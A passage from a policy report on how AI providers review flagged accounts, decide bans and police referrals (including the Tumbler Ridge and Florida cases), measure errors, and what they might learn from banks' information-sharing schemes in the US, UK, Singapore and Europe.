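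Honest users lose much of their anonymity when a provider checks their identity. A leaked or subpoenaed conversation that may otherwise have led only to an email address now leads to a passport, and that could deter someone from asking about an illness, an asylum claim or an employer's fraud. Some people cannot pass the check, because Anthropic's *Identity verification* excludes temporary paper documents and digital IDs. A provider could reduce the loss of privacy by having the verification company return only a code that stays the same each time a person applies. The provider could then count accounts per person without learning anyone's name, although a court could still order the verification company to reveal the name.

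Identity checks are easier to justify after a flag than at registration. In the example above, a provider could ask the holders of the 920 flagged and linked accounts for identification before anyone read their conversations. Many of the 200 innocent users could clear themselves, though some would have to show a passport only because they shared a network with a flagged user. Checking everyone at registration would mean collecting documents from almost 100 million innocent people to find 1,000 offenders, some of whom would get through with a bought identity.

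## Reviewing flags, acting on them and counting the errors

A flag gives a provider only a reason to look at an account, even when the account is linked to another flagged one. Someone then has to decide whether to open the conversations, how much to read, and how to respond to what they contain.

### Who reads the text, and how much

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes review in more detail than anything other large providers have published. Trained staff look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the account's behaviour over time. They work in secure systems with limited access and under confidentiality rules. They can dismiss the flag, find a breach of OpenAI's usage rules, or refer the case for deeper investigation, which OpenAI reserves for the few cases with signs of serious harm outside the chat.

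Other consumer services disclose less. According to Cheon and colleagues, Google tells Gemini users that human reviewers, including contractors' staff, read some of their data. Meta reserves the right to review conversations automatically or manually, and xAI lets authorised staff read users' content to investigate misuse. None of the three companies explains how these reviews relate to a decision to call the police.

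Business customers can prevent human review of most of their content, but OpenAI still has a person examine any image its software flags as suspected child sexual abuse material, even under zero data retention. Customers who choose these privacy settings become responsible for their users' conduct and for making any reports the law requires.

A reviewer investigating coordinated misuse rarely has to read whole accounts. If 40 accounts are suspected of working together, the reviewer could start with metadata and machine-written summaries, then open the flagged exchanges in five accounts. If all five contain homework, the reviewer can close the case without reading the other 35. If they contain parts of one phishing operation, the reviewer has grounds to open the rest. Writing down a reason before each step takes a minute and lets an auditor check the reasoning later. But reading very little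 can cause false accusations. For example, a reviewer who sees only a threatening line won't know whether it is dialogue from a novel.

### How much evidence each action needs

Let *p* be the probability that an account is involved in misuse, *B* the good done by acting against a guilty account, and *C* the harm done by acting against an innocent one. Acting does more good than harm if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently if *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*).

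If a provider considers a wrongful ban four times as bad as a missed offender, it needs to be 80% sure before it bans anyone. In the earlier example, 78% of the accounts with both a flag and a link were guilty, so the provider shouldn't ban them without review. Asking for identification does much less harm, and if *C* is only a quarter of *B*, being 20% sure is enough. The values are matters of judgment, but the formula explains why a provider may report a possible shooting on weaker evidence than it needs to ban a spammer. Preventing a shooting does so much good that even a moderate probability justifies acting.

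A reasonable scale would look like this:

| Action | Evidence that would justify it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, or loss of one feature | A plausible flag that review has not explained away | Alerts an offender |
| Ban of one account | A serious or repeated breach in that account's own activity | Loss of work and stored data |
| Ban of linked accounts | A strong link, plus signs of the same misuse in each account | Punishes people who share a card, network or reseller |
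| Report to the police | Specific facts that point to serious harm the police could prevent | Investigation or arrest, which nobody can undo |

When OpenAI bans someone, it may also ban that person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. This works for one person with several accounts, but it would be too harsh for a reseller's unconnected customers.

OpenAI lets users appeal, and it reviews each appeal "to confirm the outcome". It doesn't say whether a different person does the review or how long it takes. Appeals are of little use to people who don't know why they lost their accounts. Someone banned only for sharing a payment card with an offender can't explain the shared card unless the provider mentions it. A provider could name the type of link, such as a shared payment method, without revealing the other accounts or the exact rule, though offenders would still learn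 something about how they were detected.

### Tumbler Ridge and Florida

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence. According to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to two Canadian ministers, the software flagged the user several times and employees debated whether to tell the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. In February 2026, the account's owner, who was 18, killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

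O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister. OpenAI required evidence of "credible and imminent planning" before calling the police and had found none. Detection and human review had both worked, but what they found fell below that threshold. The ban also didn't keep the user off ChatGPT. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had a second account. Its system for catching banned users who return had missed it, although linking two accounts held by one person is about the simplest linking problem there is.

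O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria some months earlier so that it could report users who never mentioned a target, a method or a date. She added that it would report the same account if it found it today. If the change came before the shooting, as her wording suggests, rechecking accounts already banned for violence might have exposed the danger in time. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon later wanted the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and consider referring it to the national police. This would reopen the conversations of many people whom reviewers had already cleared, while rechecking only accounts banned for violence would intrude on far fewer people.

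The letter promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning offenders and periodic checks of the software's thresholds. It followed government pressure on OpenAI, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. Ministers had left a meeting with the company disappointed, and the justice minister had threatened legislation. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September. The province has also asked for a change in federal criminal law to hold AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*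 (2026).

OpenAI says it made more than 200 reports to the police between July and September 2026. It gave no earlier figure for comparison (Rijo, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026) and no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). In the same announcement, it introduced stricter limits on what ChatGPT reveals about past mass attacks, and more cautious answers when recent chats contain warning signs of violence.

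In the Florida case, Anthropic did alert the police. Dellinger (2026) relays the arrest report in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*. On 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman allegedly wrote to Claude that she was about to shoot up the sheriff's office. About 20 hours later, she allegedly wrote that she had bought a gun that day. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and reviewers judged them serious. Deputies arrested her at home on a charge of making written threats, which carries up to 15 years in prison. She told them she used Claude like a diary. Anthropic had not confirmed the case when the story broke in early October, according to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026).

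In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) describes another report by Anthropic within the same six weeks, about a San Francisco user who had allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. He notes that Anthropic has not published a threshold for either decision.

The same reporting rule could have produced the outcomes in both Tumbler Ridge and Florida, though people cite the first as proof that providers report too little and the second as proof that they report too much. The Florida messages named a target, a time and a weapon, while OpenAI's reviewers found no such plan in the Tumbler Ridge account. A provider that waits for an explicit, imminent threat will therefore report people who announce their violence and miss those who don't. Nobody knows whether the Florida woman would have acted. When no attack follows a report, it can be impossible to tell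 whether the report prevented one or was a false alarm.

### Tests for a police report

Cheon and colleagues asked when such reports are justified. They followed the information through five stages: the conversation, its detection by software, human review, referral to the police, and later use by prosecutors and courts. Each stage changes who has the text or what they use it for, so each needs its own justification. They derived eight criteria, mostly from American rules on when doctors, therapists and email companies may break confidentiality. A company must always meet the "required" criteria and may depart from the "presumptive" ones only under narrow exceptions that it has published in advance.

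| Criterion | Strength | What the six companies' documents disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Serious danger to life or safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits reports to this |
| Harm is imminent | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits reports to this |
| Identifiable target | Presumptive | No company requires one |
| A person decides, on facts, using factors published in advance | Required | Only OpenAI commits to human review; none publishes the deciding facts |
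| Suitable recipient, so that self-harm does not go to the police | Recommended | Only OpenAI excludes self-harm |
| Minimum information | Required | Only Microsoft limits the amount |
| Separate control over use as grounds for punishment | Recommended, for the state | Not assessed |
| Notice of the rules beforehand, and of the report afterwards | Required beforehand, recommended afterwards | Only OpenAI describes the whole procedure; none promises to tell the user afterwards |

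Three of the researchers rated the 27 documents independently and agreed on 41 of 48 judgments. OpenAI's good results depend on which of its documents takes priority. Its safety notice mentions only imminent danger to others, but its privacy policy lets it share data with governments to protect property, among other purposes. If the privacy policy takes priority, no company limits its reports to danger to life or safety. Five of the companies promise in principle to tell users when a government asks for their data, so they could make a similar promise about reports they make without being asked.

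Based on the published messages, the Florida report meets the criteria for danger, imminence and target. The prosecution is harder to justify because, as Cheon and colleagues point out, some threat laws assume another person could see the threat. They propose that a judge review the case before the state punishes someone for the conversation itself. For cases like Tumbler Ridge, they would allow a report without a known target or date if the user describes concrete preparations, such as buying a gun for an attack, and a reviewer confirms that the user intends to carry it out and has a realistic chance of doing so. It isn't publicly clear whether the account OpenAI banned would have met that test.

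These criteria fit coordinated misuse less well because they rule out reports when only property is in danger, which would prevent a provider from reporting a phishing ring to the police. That restriction makes sense for someone who confides in a chatbot, but much less for the operators of 300 fraudulent accounts, especially if the provider sends only payment and network details and lets a court decide on any further requests.

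### A wider duty to warn

American law permits emergency reports but does not require them. One proposal would change this by adapting the 1976 *Tarasoff* ruling, in which California's supreme court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously threatens. In Lior's version (2026), as summarised by Cheon and colleagues, AI companies could owe a narrow duty to protect or warn, decided case by case.

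The best argument for a duty is that the provider may be the only one that knows about the danger. In Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI had the conversations, had a team to read them and could call the police, and nobody else could have acted on that information. Without a duty, each company also privately decides, by its own standard, how much danger to tolerate. A legal rule would apply to all of them and let the public debate what the threshold should be.

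A therapist, however, knows the patient and can ask another question, whereas a provider's reviewer sees text from one stranger among hundreds of millions of users. Fear of lawsuits would also push companies to report doubtful cases, since failing to prevent a death would cost them far more than sending police to a user needlessly. And people who expect to be reported may stop talking. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the anger when OpenAI disclosed the practice in 2025. Cheon and colleagues cite research showing that readers visited sensitive Wikipedia articles less after Edward Snowden exposed American surveillance, and that some patients hide suicidal thoughts because they fear forced treatment. They concede that the surveillance evidence is only an analogy. If chatbot users react the same way, providers will lose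 warnings they now receive and chances to direct people to help.

A duty limited to specific facts that a reviewer has already found would avoid much of this. Companies would not have to search, so their monitoring would also be less likely to count as a government search under the Fourth Amendment.

### What mass reporting did to child protection

US law already requires companies that find child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), whether or not a child is in immediate danger. NCMEC passes the reports to the police. *The strengths and weaknesses of the online child safety ecosystem* (Grossman and colleagues, 2024), which Cheon and colleagues cite, documented poor-quality reports and overloaded police.

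AI companies have since added to the volume. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day. OpenAI explains that it may file several reports about the same user or image and that the total includes supplements to earlier reports, so the number of reports is not the number of offenders. Investigators have to work out which reports belong together before they can decide which are urgent. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announces that the company released a new detection tool in November 2026, together with support for investigators. The support is at least as important as the tool, because better detection means more reports for the same officers to read.

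Reports about violent talk would probably be worse on average than reports about child abuse images. An abuse image is usually illegal in itself, and software can match many images against known files. A violent message may come from a novelist, someone joking, an angry employee or someone who intends to kill. If OpenAI reported violence as often as it reports child abuse, the police would receive about 63,000 reports a quarter instead of 200. At two hours per report (an invented figure), checking them would take about 250 full-time officers.

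### Counting the errors

A provider can estimate how much it misses by planting test campaigns. A team that doesn't know the detection rules opens accounts, divides a harmless imitation of an attack among them, and records whether the monitors detect it. Small tests give rough estimates. If the monitors catch 18 of 20 campaigns, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The tests also cover only methods that the testers thought of.

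A provider can also use real cases to estimate the share of campaigns its software catches. Suppose the software finds 40 campaigns, outside tips reveal 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The software then caught 12 of the 30 that others found, or 40%. If it catches 40% of all campaigns, there were about 100, and both methods missed about 42 of them. The true total is probably higher, because conspicuous campaigns tend to end up on both lists.

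A second reviewer can estimate the false positive rate by checking a random sample of decisions without knowing the first reviewer's conclusions. If 15 of 300 sampled bans are wrong, the error rate is about 5%, plus or minus 2.5 percentage points, so 10,000 bans would include roughly 250 to 750 innocent people. The sample should also include dismissed flags, because a reviewer could avoid every wrongful ban by dismissing all flags, including those that identified real misuse.

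Successful appeals are easier to count, but they leave out wrongly banned users who don't appeal or whose appeals fail. Suppose 500 of those 10,000 bans were wrong, 50 of the people affected appealed, and 40 of them won. The provider could truthfully report that it had reversed only 0.4% of its bans, even though 5% were wrong. A low reversal rate may mean that the bans were accurate or that the appeal form was hard to find.

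Arrests are a poor measure of whether a provider's reports to the police were correct, because the police may arrest someone who was never going to act. The provider could instead ask the police to classify each report afterwards as useful, unfounded or impossible to assess. This would also show whether the reports contain enough information to act on.

Outside auditors need to check who opened which records. Each time an employee reads a conversation, the system should log the employee, the account, the time, the related flag and the reason. To reveal secret changes to the log, the system can calculate a fingerprint *hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁, *eᵢ*) for each new entry *eᵢ*, where *H* is a cryptographic hash function and *hᵢ*₋₁ is the previous fingerprint. Altering an old entry changes every fingerprint after it, so an auditor who regularly receives the latest fingerprint can detect the change. The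 auditor can also look for records that someone opened without a flag, such as those of a celebrity or a former partner. The log will miss some access if staff can read the database another way, so the auditor also has to test whether they can.

Providers publish few of these figures. Anthropic has released half-yearly totals of banned accounts, appeals and successful appeals. OpenAI publishes figures on its child-abuse reports and the requests it receives from governments. Emergency requests rose from 10 in the second half of 2025, when OpenAI disclosed data in one case, to 28 in the first half of 2026. In the following quarter OpenAI made more than 200 reports to the police, far more than the number of emergency requests it receives. Christakis (2026), cited by Cheon and colleagues, found that the criteria, numbers and error rates of such reports remain largely undisclosed.

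OpenAI has promised to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026 and how well its safeguards worked, according to Sina's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026). The company will choose what the report includes, and outsiders have had difficulty getting more information. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026), by The Canadian Press, reports that OpenAI is contesting an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the Tumbler Ridge case. An auditor who depends on the company's consent would have even less power than the commissioner to demand documents.

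## How banks lawfully share suspicions about customers

Most countries require banks to report suspicious customers to the state, and some also let banks warn each other. Suppose a gang has €400,000 from drug sales. It sets up eight small companies, each with an account at a different bank, and each company receives €50,000 as payment for an invoice. Within two days, every company pays the money to another of the eight. Each bank sees only a small business that receives a payment and then pays a supplier. Anyone who compared all eight accounts would notice the money moving in a circle.

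The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets international anti-money-laundering standards. Its *Partnering in the Fight Against Financial Crime* (2022) points out that information from a second bank can fill gaps in what the first bank knows, but can also clear a customer whose payment looked unusual to the first. The UK's data protection regulator agreed, suggesting that collaboration could raise detection rates and reduce false positives. Sharing a little data about a few people may therefore spare others an investigation, but only if banks use it to drop suspicions as well as to confirm them.

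### Reports to the state

A bank that suspects money laundering files a suspicious activity report with its country's financial intelligence unit, a government office that collects and analyses these reports and passes leads to investigators. The American unit, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), counted 4.7 million reports for fiscal year 2024, or about 12,870 a day (FinCEN, 2025). Ten institutions filed roughly 45% of them.

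Banks must keep these reports secret from the customer, who might otherwise move the money or destroy evidence. Telling the customer is called tipping off and is a crime in some countries, including the UK. The secrecy can also apply between banks. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* notes that an American bank may not show another bank a suspicious activity report or reveal that one exists. The bank may share the facts behind its suspicion, but only if the law allows it to discuss the customer at all.

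A financial intelligence unit could in theory reconstruct the ring of eight companies from eight separate reports. But each bank files a report only if its own part of the ring looks suspicious, and perhaps no part does. AI providers have the same difficulty with a project made up of requests that all score below a classifier's threshold.

Direct sharing between banks usually needs a legal gateway, a statutory provision that permits disclosures that confidentiality or privacy law would otherwise forbid. In a survey for FATF's *Information Sharing to Combat Illicit Finance* (2026), about 41% of responding countries said legal gateways affected how much detail they could share. Over three-quarters share general warning signs, such as typical payment patterns, with the private sector, and 55 to 65% exchange information about particular cases. Sharing between private firms is the least developed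 kind in most countries.

### The United States: sections 314(a) and 314(b)

Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 lets investigators ask thousands of financial institutions about a suspect at once. According to a FinCEN fact sheet (2025), a law enforcement agency first certifies that it has credible evidence of money laundering or terrorist financing. FinCEN then posts the suspect's name, address and other identifying details on a secure website. Institutions search for accounts from the past 12 months and other transactions from the past six, and they have two weeks to report any match. If they find nothing, they do not reply. A match is only a lead, and investigators still need a subpoena or another legal order to get the bank's documents.

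This protects people who do not match, because their records never leave the bank. But it also gives the suspect's name to a very large number of institutions before anyone has proved anything.

Section 314(b) protects financial institutions from liability when they voluntarily share information with each other, provided they register with FinCEN and follow the rules. On 12 June 2026 FinCEN issued guidance stating that banks may share suspicions of fraud under this section even if they have not identified any laundered proceeds. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* (2026) reports that banks may exchange any type of personal information except suspicious activity reports, and may do so in real time. The U.S. Treasury gave examples that would also be useful to an AI provider, including network addresses, several accounts with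 similar identifying details, and logins from distant places.

A bank may send a warning even if it has no reason to think the recipient has a related customer. According to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)*, the rules allow recipients to use shared information when deciding whether to open or keep an account. They may not use it for purposes unrelated to fighting financial crime, such as marketing.

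The legal protection is less certain than FinCEN's guidance suggests. Daniel Stipano, a former official at a federal bank regulator, told American Banker that no court has tested the protection and that the statute mentions money laundering and terrorist financing but not fraud. A later administration could also withdraw the guidance. American banks have been sharing information under the statute for two decades and are still asking Congress for clearer protection.

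### The United Kingdom: a taskforce and two statutes

The UK's Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce, now called JMLIT+, brings banks together with the police and other authorities. The National Economic Crime Centre, part of the National Crime Agency, leads it with the City of London Police. Members undergo security vetting and help with requests for information about particular cases. They may share what they learn within their own corporate group but not outside it. The agency has wider powers to share information, though it first asks for consent from the member that provided it. Under a newer arrangement called Data Fusion, a team of analysts from the public and private sectors examines large datasets from members.

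British law also lets firms share information directly. The Criminal Finances Act 2017 created a voluntary procedure for suspected money laundering and terrorist financing, but FATF found only six uses of it in 2020 and 2021 and none since. Legal permission alone is evidently not enough to make banks share. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 offers another route that covers all economic crime. According to *Market Watch 85* (2026), a newsletter from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the act protects firms from civil liability, including for breach of confidentiality, when they share customer information to prevent, detect or investigate such crime.

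In an example the British government gave FATF, Bank A warned Bank B about a customer who had deposited large amounts of cash and quickly transferred the money to an account at Bank B. Using the warning and its own records, but without continuous access to Bank A's data, Bank B uncovered a network that had moved more than £10 million, some of it legitimate. It restricted accounts holding over £1 million and sent seven warnings to other institutions. It also wrote a new monitoring rule based on the case, which generated more than 200 alerts in testing and led to over 80 suspicious activity reports.

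### One exchange on Singapore's COSMIC

Singapore has the most carefully graded system. Its central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), developed a platform called COSMIC with six large commercial banks and launched it in April 2024. COSMIC initially covered three risks: misuse of companies, laundering through international trade, and financing weapons of mass destruction. MAS allows a bank to share customer information only if the customer's profile or behaviour shows certain objectively defined warning signs, known as red flags (MAS, 2024).

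Consider a furniture company with an account at Bank A. It receives large payments from a chemicals dealer and sends most of the money back within days. Both the unrelated industries and the return of the money are on the list of typical red flags in Allen & Gledhill (2021), a law firm's account of the original proposal. Under that proposal, the exchange would proceed as follows:

1. Bank A asks the furniture company for an explanation. The company gives inconsistent answers and supplies invoices that look forged, which adds further red flags.
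2. With several red flags present, Bank A sends a *Request* to Bank B, where the chemicals dealer has its account. It describes the red flags and the relevant details of its customer. It may ask only for information that would help to confirm or clear the suspicion.
3. Bank B considers whether its information would help. If so, it replies within a reasonable time. It might explain that the dealer owns the furniture company and has a documented loan with it, which could resolve the matter. Or it might report that the same person secretly controls both companies.
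4. If the activity reaches a higher threshold, Bank A sends a *Provide* message to other banks with links to it, without waiting for them to ask. Each recipient must then assess its own customer.
5. If Bank A has also filed a suspicious transaction report, as Singapore calls it, and decided to end the relationship, it places an *Alert* on a shared watchlist. Other banks check their customers against the list and treat a match as one part of their own assessment.

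| Message | Threshold | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Several red flags | A bank linked to the activity |
| Provide | A higher level of red flags | Banks linked to the activity |
| Alert | The higher level, a report to the authorities and a decision to drop the customer | All participating banks |

The exact thresholds are secret. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets Amendment Act 2023 establishing platform to facilitate sharing* describes the same three kinds of message in the final law and explains that MAS gives the criteria to participating banks privately so that criminals cannot evade them. The public therefore cannot judge whether the thresholds are fair, but the regulator knows them and all the banks apply the same ones.

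The proposal also required a bank to give a customer an adequate opportunity to address the bank's concerns before dropping that customer, and to keep a record of its assessment. Banks had to restrict staff access and log each use of the platform. In return, they were protected from civil lawsuits if they acted in good faith and with reasonable care. MAS can read everything on COSMIC, so it can check whether banks are misusing it. Sharing was to be voluntary at first, and some of it compulsory later. NetNewsLedger's *Singapore Grows Its Bank-Spy-Network to Catch More Money Launderers* (2026) reported in October that Singapore was expanding the system.

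### Canada, France and Germany

Since March 2025, Canadian businesses subject to anti-money-laundering rules have been able to exchange information about laundering, terrorist financing and sanctions evasion under a code of practice. The federal privacy commissioner must approve the code before any sharing starts and has up to 135 days to decide. The review delays sharing, but participants then know that the commissioner has accepted their rules, and the commissioner can reject excessive sharing before it harms anyone.

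France shares much less data. On 7 May 2026 its central bank, the Banque de France, opened a national register of account numbers that banks and other payment companies suspect of involvement in fraud. A bank can check the register before it sends a customer's money to an unfamiliar account. The register holds no names, and entries expire after 13 months. The French government told FATF that the register contains no personally identifiable information. That claim is doubtful under the GDPR, since the bank that issued an account number can easily identify its holder. Still, the register shows how little data a useful warning needs, and it resembles the exchange of card identifiers that would be easiest for AI providers to justify in Europe.

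In Germany, three banks have used a system called safeAML since April 2025. German banks could already ask each other about suspicious transactions, but doing so by hand was slow and expensive. SafeAML sends the requests through EuroDaT, a trustee owned by the state of Hesse. The system also analyses links between suspicious transactions at different banks and gives the results only to the participants. EuroDaT has no access to the transaction data. The project agreed its procedure with Hesse's data protection authority. BaFin, the federal financial regulator, is following the project but not taking part.

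The table compares these arrangements.

| Scheme | Who shares | What triggers sharing | What they share | Who supervises | Main protection for customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US 314(a) | Investigators and financial institutions | Credible evidence of laundering or terrorism | Suspects' details; matches in reply | FinCEN | Documents need a separate legal order |
| US 314(b) | Registered financial institutions | Suspected laundering, terrorism or, according to FinCEN, fraud | Anything relevant except suspicious activity reports | FinCEN and bank regulators | Limits on use |
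| UK JMLIT+ | Authorities and vetted firms | Cases and priority threats | Case information, alerts, some large datasets | National Economic Crime Centre | Vetting and limits on passing information on |
| UK 2023 act | Regulated firms | Prevention, detection or investigation of economic crime | Customer information | Financial regulators | Data protection law |
| Singapore COSMIC | Participating banks | Several red flags | Customer details, transactions and risk analysis | MAS, which sees every exchange | Graded thresholds and a chance to explain |
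| Canada | Regulated firms with an approved code | Laundering, terrorist financing or sanctions evasion | What the code allows | Privacy commissioner approves the code | Approval before sharing starts |
| France | Banks and payment companies | Suspected fraud | Account numbers | Banque de France hosts the register | No names; 13-month limit |
| Germany safeAML | Three banks | Suspicious transactions | Answers to requests and results of joint analysis | Hesse's data protection authority coordinated the procedure | Trustee cannot read transactions |

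### Article 75 of the EU regulation

The EU has so far left most of these arrangements to its member states. Article 75 of its new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 2027, will give banks and other regulated businesses a common legal basis for sharing information in partnerships. Public authorities may join where appropriate. Before a partnership starts, financial supervisors, in consultation with data protection authorities, must verify that it has suitable compliance mechanisms. The partnership must also have completed a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data it will use.

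FATF expects more partnerships to form as a result. SafeAML already regards itself as a possible Article 75 partnership, and a network of European authorities and banks organised through Europol is preparing a practical guide. The article should settle whether banks may form such partnerships, though each one must still show under the GDPR that its sharing is necessary and proportionate. AI providers in Europe still have to work out for themselves whether they may form similar partnerships.

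### Does sharing reduce crime?

Most published evidence is counts of what banks and investigators did. The table gives the main figures, nearly all of which come from governments that run or support the schemes.

| Scheme and period | Reported result | What it measures | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| US 314(a), February 2003 to August 2005 | 2,994 suspects, 77 arrests, 10 convictions | Early results of investigations | FinCEN |
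| US 314(b), fiscal year 2024 | 48,223 suspicious activity reports mentioned it | Reports of suspicion | FinCEN |
| UK 2023 act, sample of six institutions | 65% of investigations prompted by shared intelligence led to "positive risk management action" | Decisions by the receiving institutions | British government |
| UK example of Banks A and B | £159,000 frozen at first, £515,000 later | Money the authorities froze | British government |
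| Australia's Fintel Alliance | About A$4 million in suspected laundering found | Suspicions | Australian government |
| Singapore's Anti-Scam Centre, 2025 | Over S$140 million recovered | Stolen money recovered | Singaporean government |

The 314(b) figure is about 1% of all suspicious activity reports in the United States that year. More than 6,100 institutions had registered, but only 1,693 mentioned the programme in a report. These reports probably understate the programme's use, because a bank that clears a customer with another bank's help has nothing to report. Even so, the low count suggests that most registered institutions use the programme rarely, if at all.

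The published evidence for 314(a) has become weaker as the programme has grown. An early FinCEN fact sheet gave arrests, indictments and convictions up to August 2005, when many cases would still have been under way. A later version, from around 2013, was based on feedback for only 47% of requests. By September 2025 the programme had processed 8,125 requests, but that month's fact sheet gives no outcomes. FinCEN ought to be able to report how many of the thousands of people whose names it circulates turned out to be guilty.

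The British figure of 65% is encouraging, but it's hard to interpret without knowing how many investigations there were or what counted as positive action, which might have included closing an innocent customer's account. It would help to compare it with the same percentage for investigations that began with the bank's own alerts. In the example of Banks A and B, the first £159,000 frozen was less than 2% of the £10 million that had passed through the network, though the investigations were ongoing.

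Singapore's Anti-Scam Centre, which is separate from COSMIC, has stronger evidence of a direct benefit because recovering stolen money helps victims. The police run the centre with more than 180 partners, including banks, telecommunications firms and online marketplaces. Fast sharing matters because scammers move money within hours. The centre recovered about 16% of the more than S$900 million that people reported losing in 2025, though this recovery rate doesn't measure whether fewer people fell for scams.

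Some of the figures in FATF's 2026 report also need checking. According to Austria's entry, a new working group on shell companies almost doubled results in six months. Freezing orders rose from 117 in all of 2025 to 181 by June 2026, but the value of confiscation orders apparently fell from €186 million to €18.2 million. One of the amounts may be a misprint.

FATF acknowledges that the evidence is generally weak. In 2022 it expected the data to improve as the schemes matured, but in 2026 it still described measuring their success as a challenge. It found little data on whether partnerships improve the quality of suspicious transaction reports, and no indicators of whether they make banks better at compliance.

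A real test would have to measure crime at banks both inside and outside a scheme. Suppose laundering falls by S$100 million at the six COSMIC banks but rises by S$70 million elsewhere because criminals have moved their accounts. The six banks could truthfully report the S$100 million drop, but laundering in the country would have fallen by only S$30 million. Global Compliance News' *Singapore MAS proposes information sharing platform to prevent money laundering* (2021) reports that MAS planned to watch for criminals moving to non-participating institutions and to help those institutions tighten their controls.

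Fraud is easier to measure than laundering because victims notice their losses. American consumers reported losing $15.9 billion in 2025, up from about $12 billion in 2024, according to Federal Trade Commission figures cited by American Banker. Banks could share information under section 314(b) throughout that period, but the rise doesn't prove that sharing failed, because losses might have been even higher without it. To test whether sharing reduces fraud, a government could add banks to a scheme in random order and compare fraud losses among their customers, while also checking whether losses rose at banks still waiting to join.

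The evidence so far indicates that sharing helps banks find networks they would otherwise miss and sometimes lets them stop money before it moves out of reach. The published figures don't establish that sharing reduces crime overall, or that its benefits outweigh the harm to customers.

### Which of these features AI providers have

COSMIC combines a specific statute, a short list of crimes, graded thresholds and a regulator that sees every exchange. Other schemes have lasted with fewer of these features. American banks, for example, have used section 314(b) for two decades without graded thresholds or a regulator reading their messages. A clear legal basis is the most common feature, and it looks even more important given the collapse of several joint monitoring schemes. Thresholds and supervision do more to protect customers than to keep a scheme running.

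The only comparable statute for AI providers is the American CISA 2015, which covers cyberattacks. Providers share information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. That subject is narrow, but they have a strong commercial interest in it, so a regulator might reasonably want to know what they tell each other.

Providers have no public set of common thresholds either. OpenAI assigns categories and severity levels to alerts from business customers' traffic, but another provider might rate the same conduct differently. The Singaporean approach could answer providers' objection that publishing thresholds would help offenders, because providers could agree on criteria and disclose them in confidence to a regulator. No public authority currently has the role for AI providers that MAS has in COSMIC, where it can access every exchange and punish misuse.

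Banks also have to verify their customers' identities, so a warning usually concerns a known person or company. Even if a new law let AI providers share warnings, they might have only a user's email address and payment card, so the same warning would be weaker evidence against an AI user than against a bank customer.

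## Why joint monitoring schemes between banks collapsed

In most of the schemes that have lasted, banks exchange information about customers they already suspect. In joint monitoring, banks instead put the payments of ordinary customers into one system, and software searches them for networks nobody yet suspects. Such a system could find the ring of eight companies. Dutch banks built the best-known example, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL), and gave it up after four years. A Nordic company called Invidem, a project in Singapore and another at the payment network Swift also failed, but much less is public about those three.

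### Transaction Monitoring Netherlands

TMNL grew out of meetings that the Dutch central bank hosted in 2017 and 2018, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The banks had a strong motive to take part. In September 2018, ING paid €775 million to settle claims that for years it had failed to check who owned its accounts or monitor transactions properly. A year later, prosecutors confirmed a similar investigation of ABN Amro. In July 2020, these two banks founded TMNL with Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank.

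The banks had already tested joint monitoring on one year of their transactions. Couvée (2020), in *Dutch Banks Forge Ahead with Joint Transaction Monitoring*, cites the project's manager, Jeroen Rijpkema, as saying that the test exposed previously unknown criminal schemes, including cocaine smuggling through companies that import fruit and vegetables from Latin America. A single bank would see only an importer making ordinary payments to its suppliers. The article doesn't mention how many companies were involved or whether courts convicted anyone.

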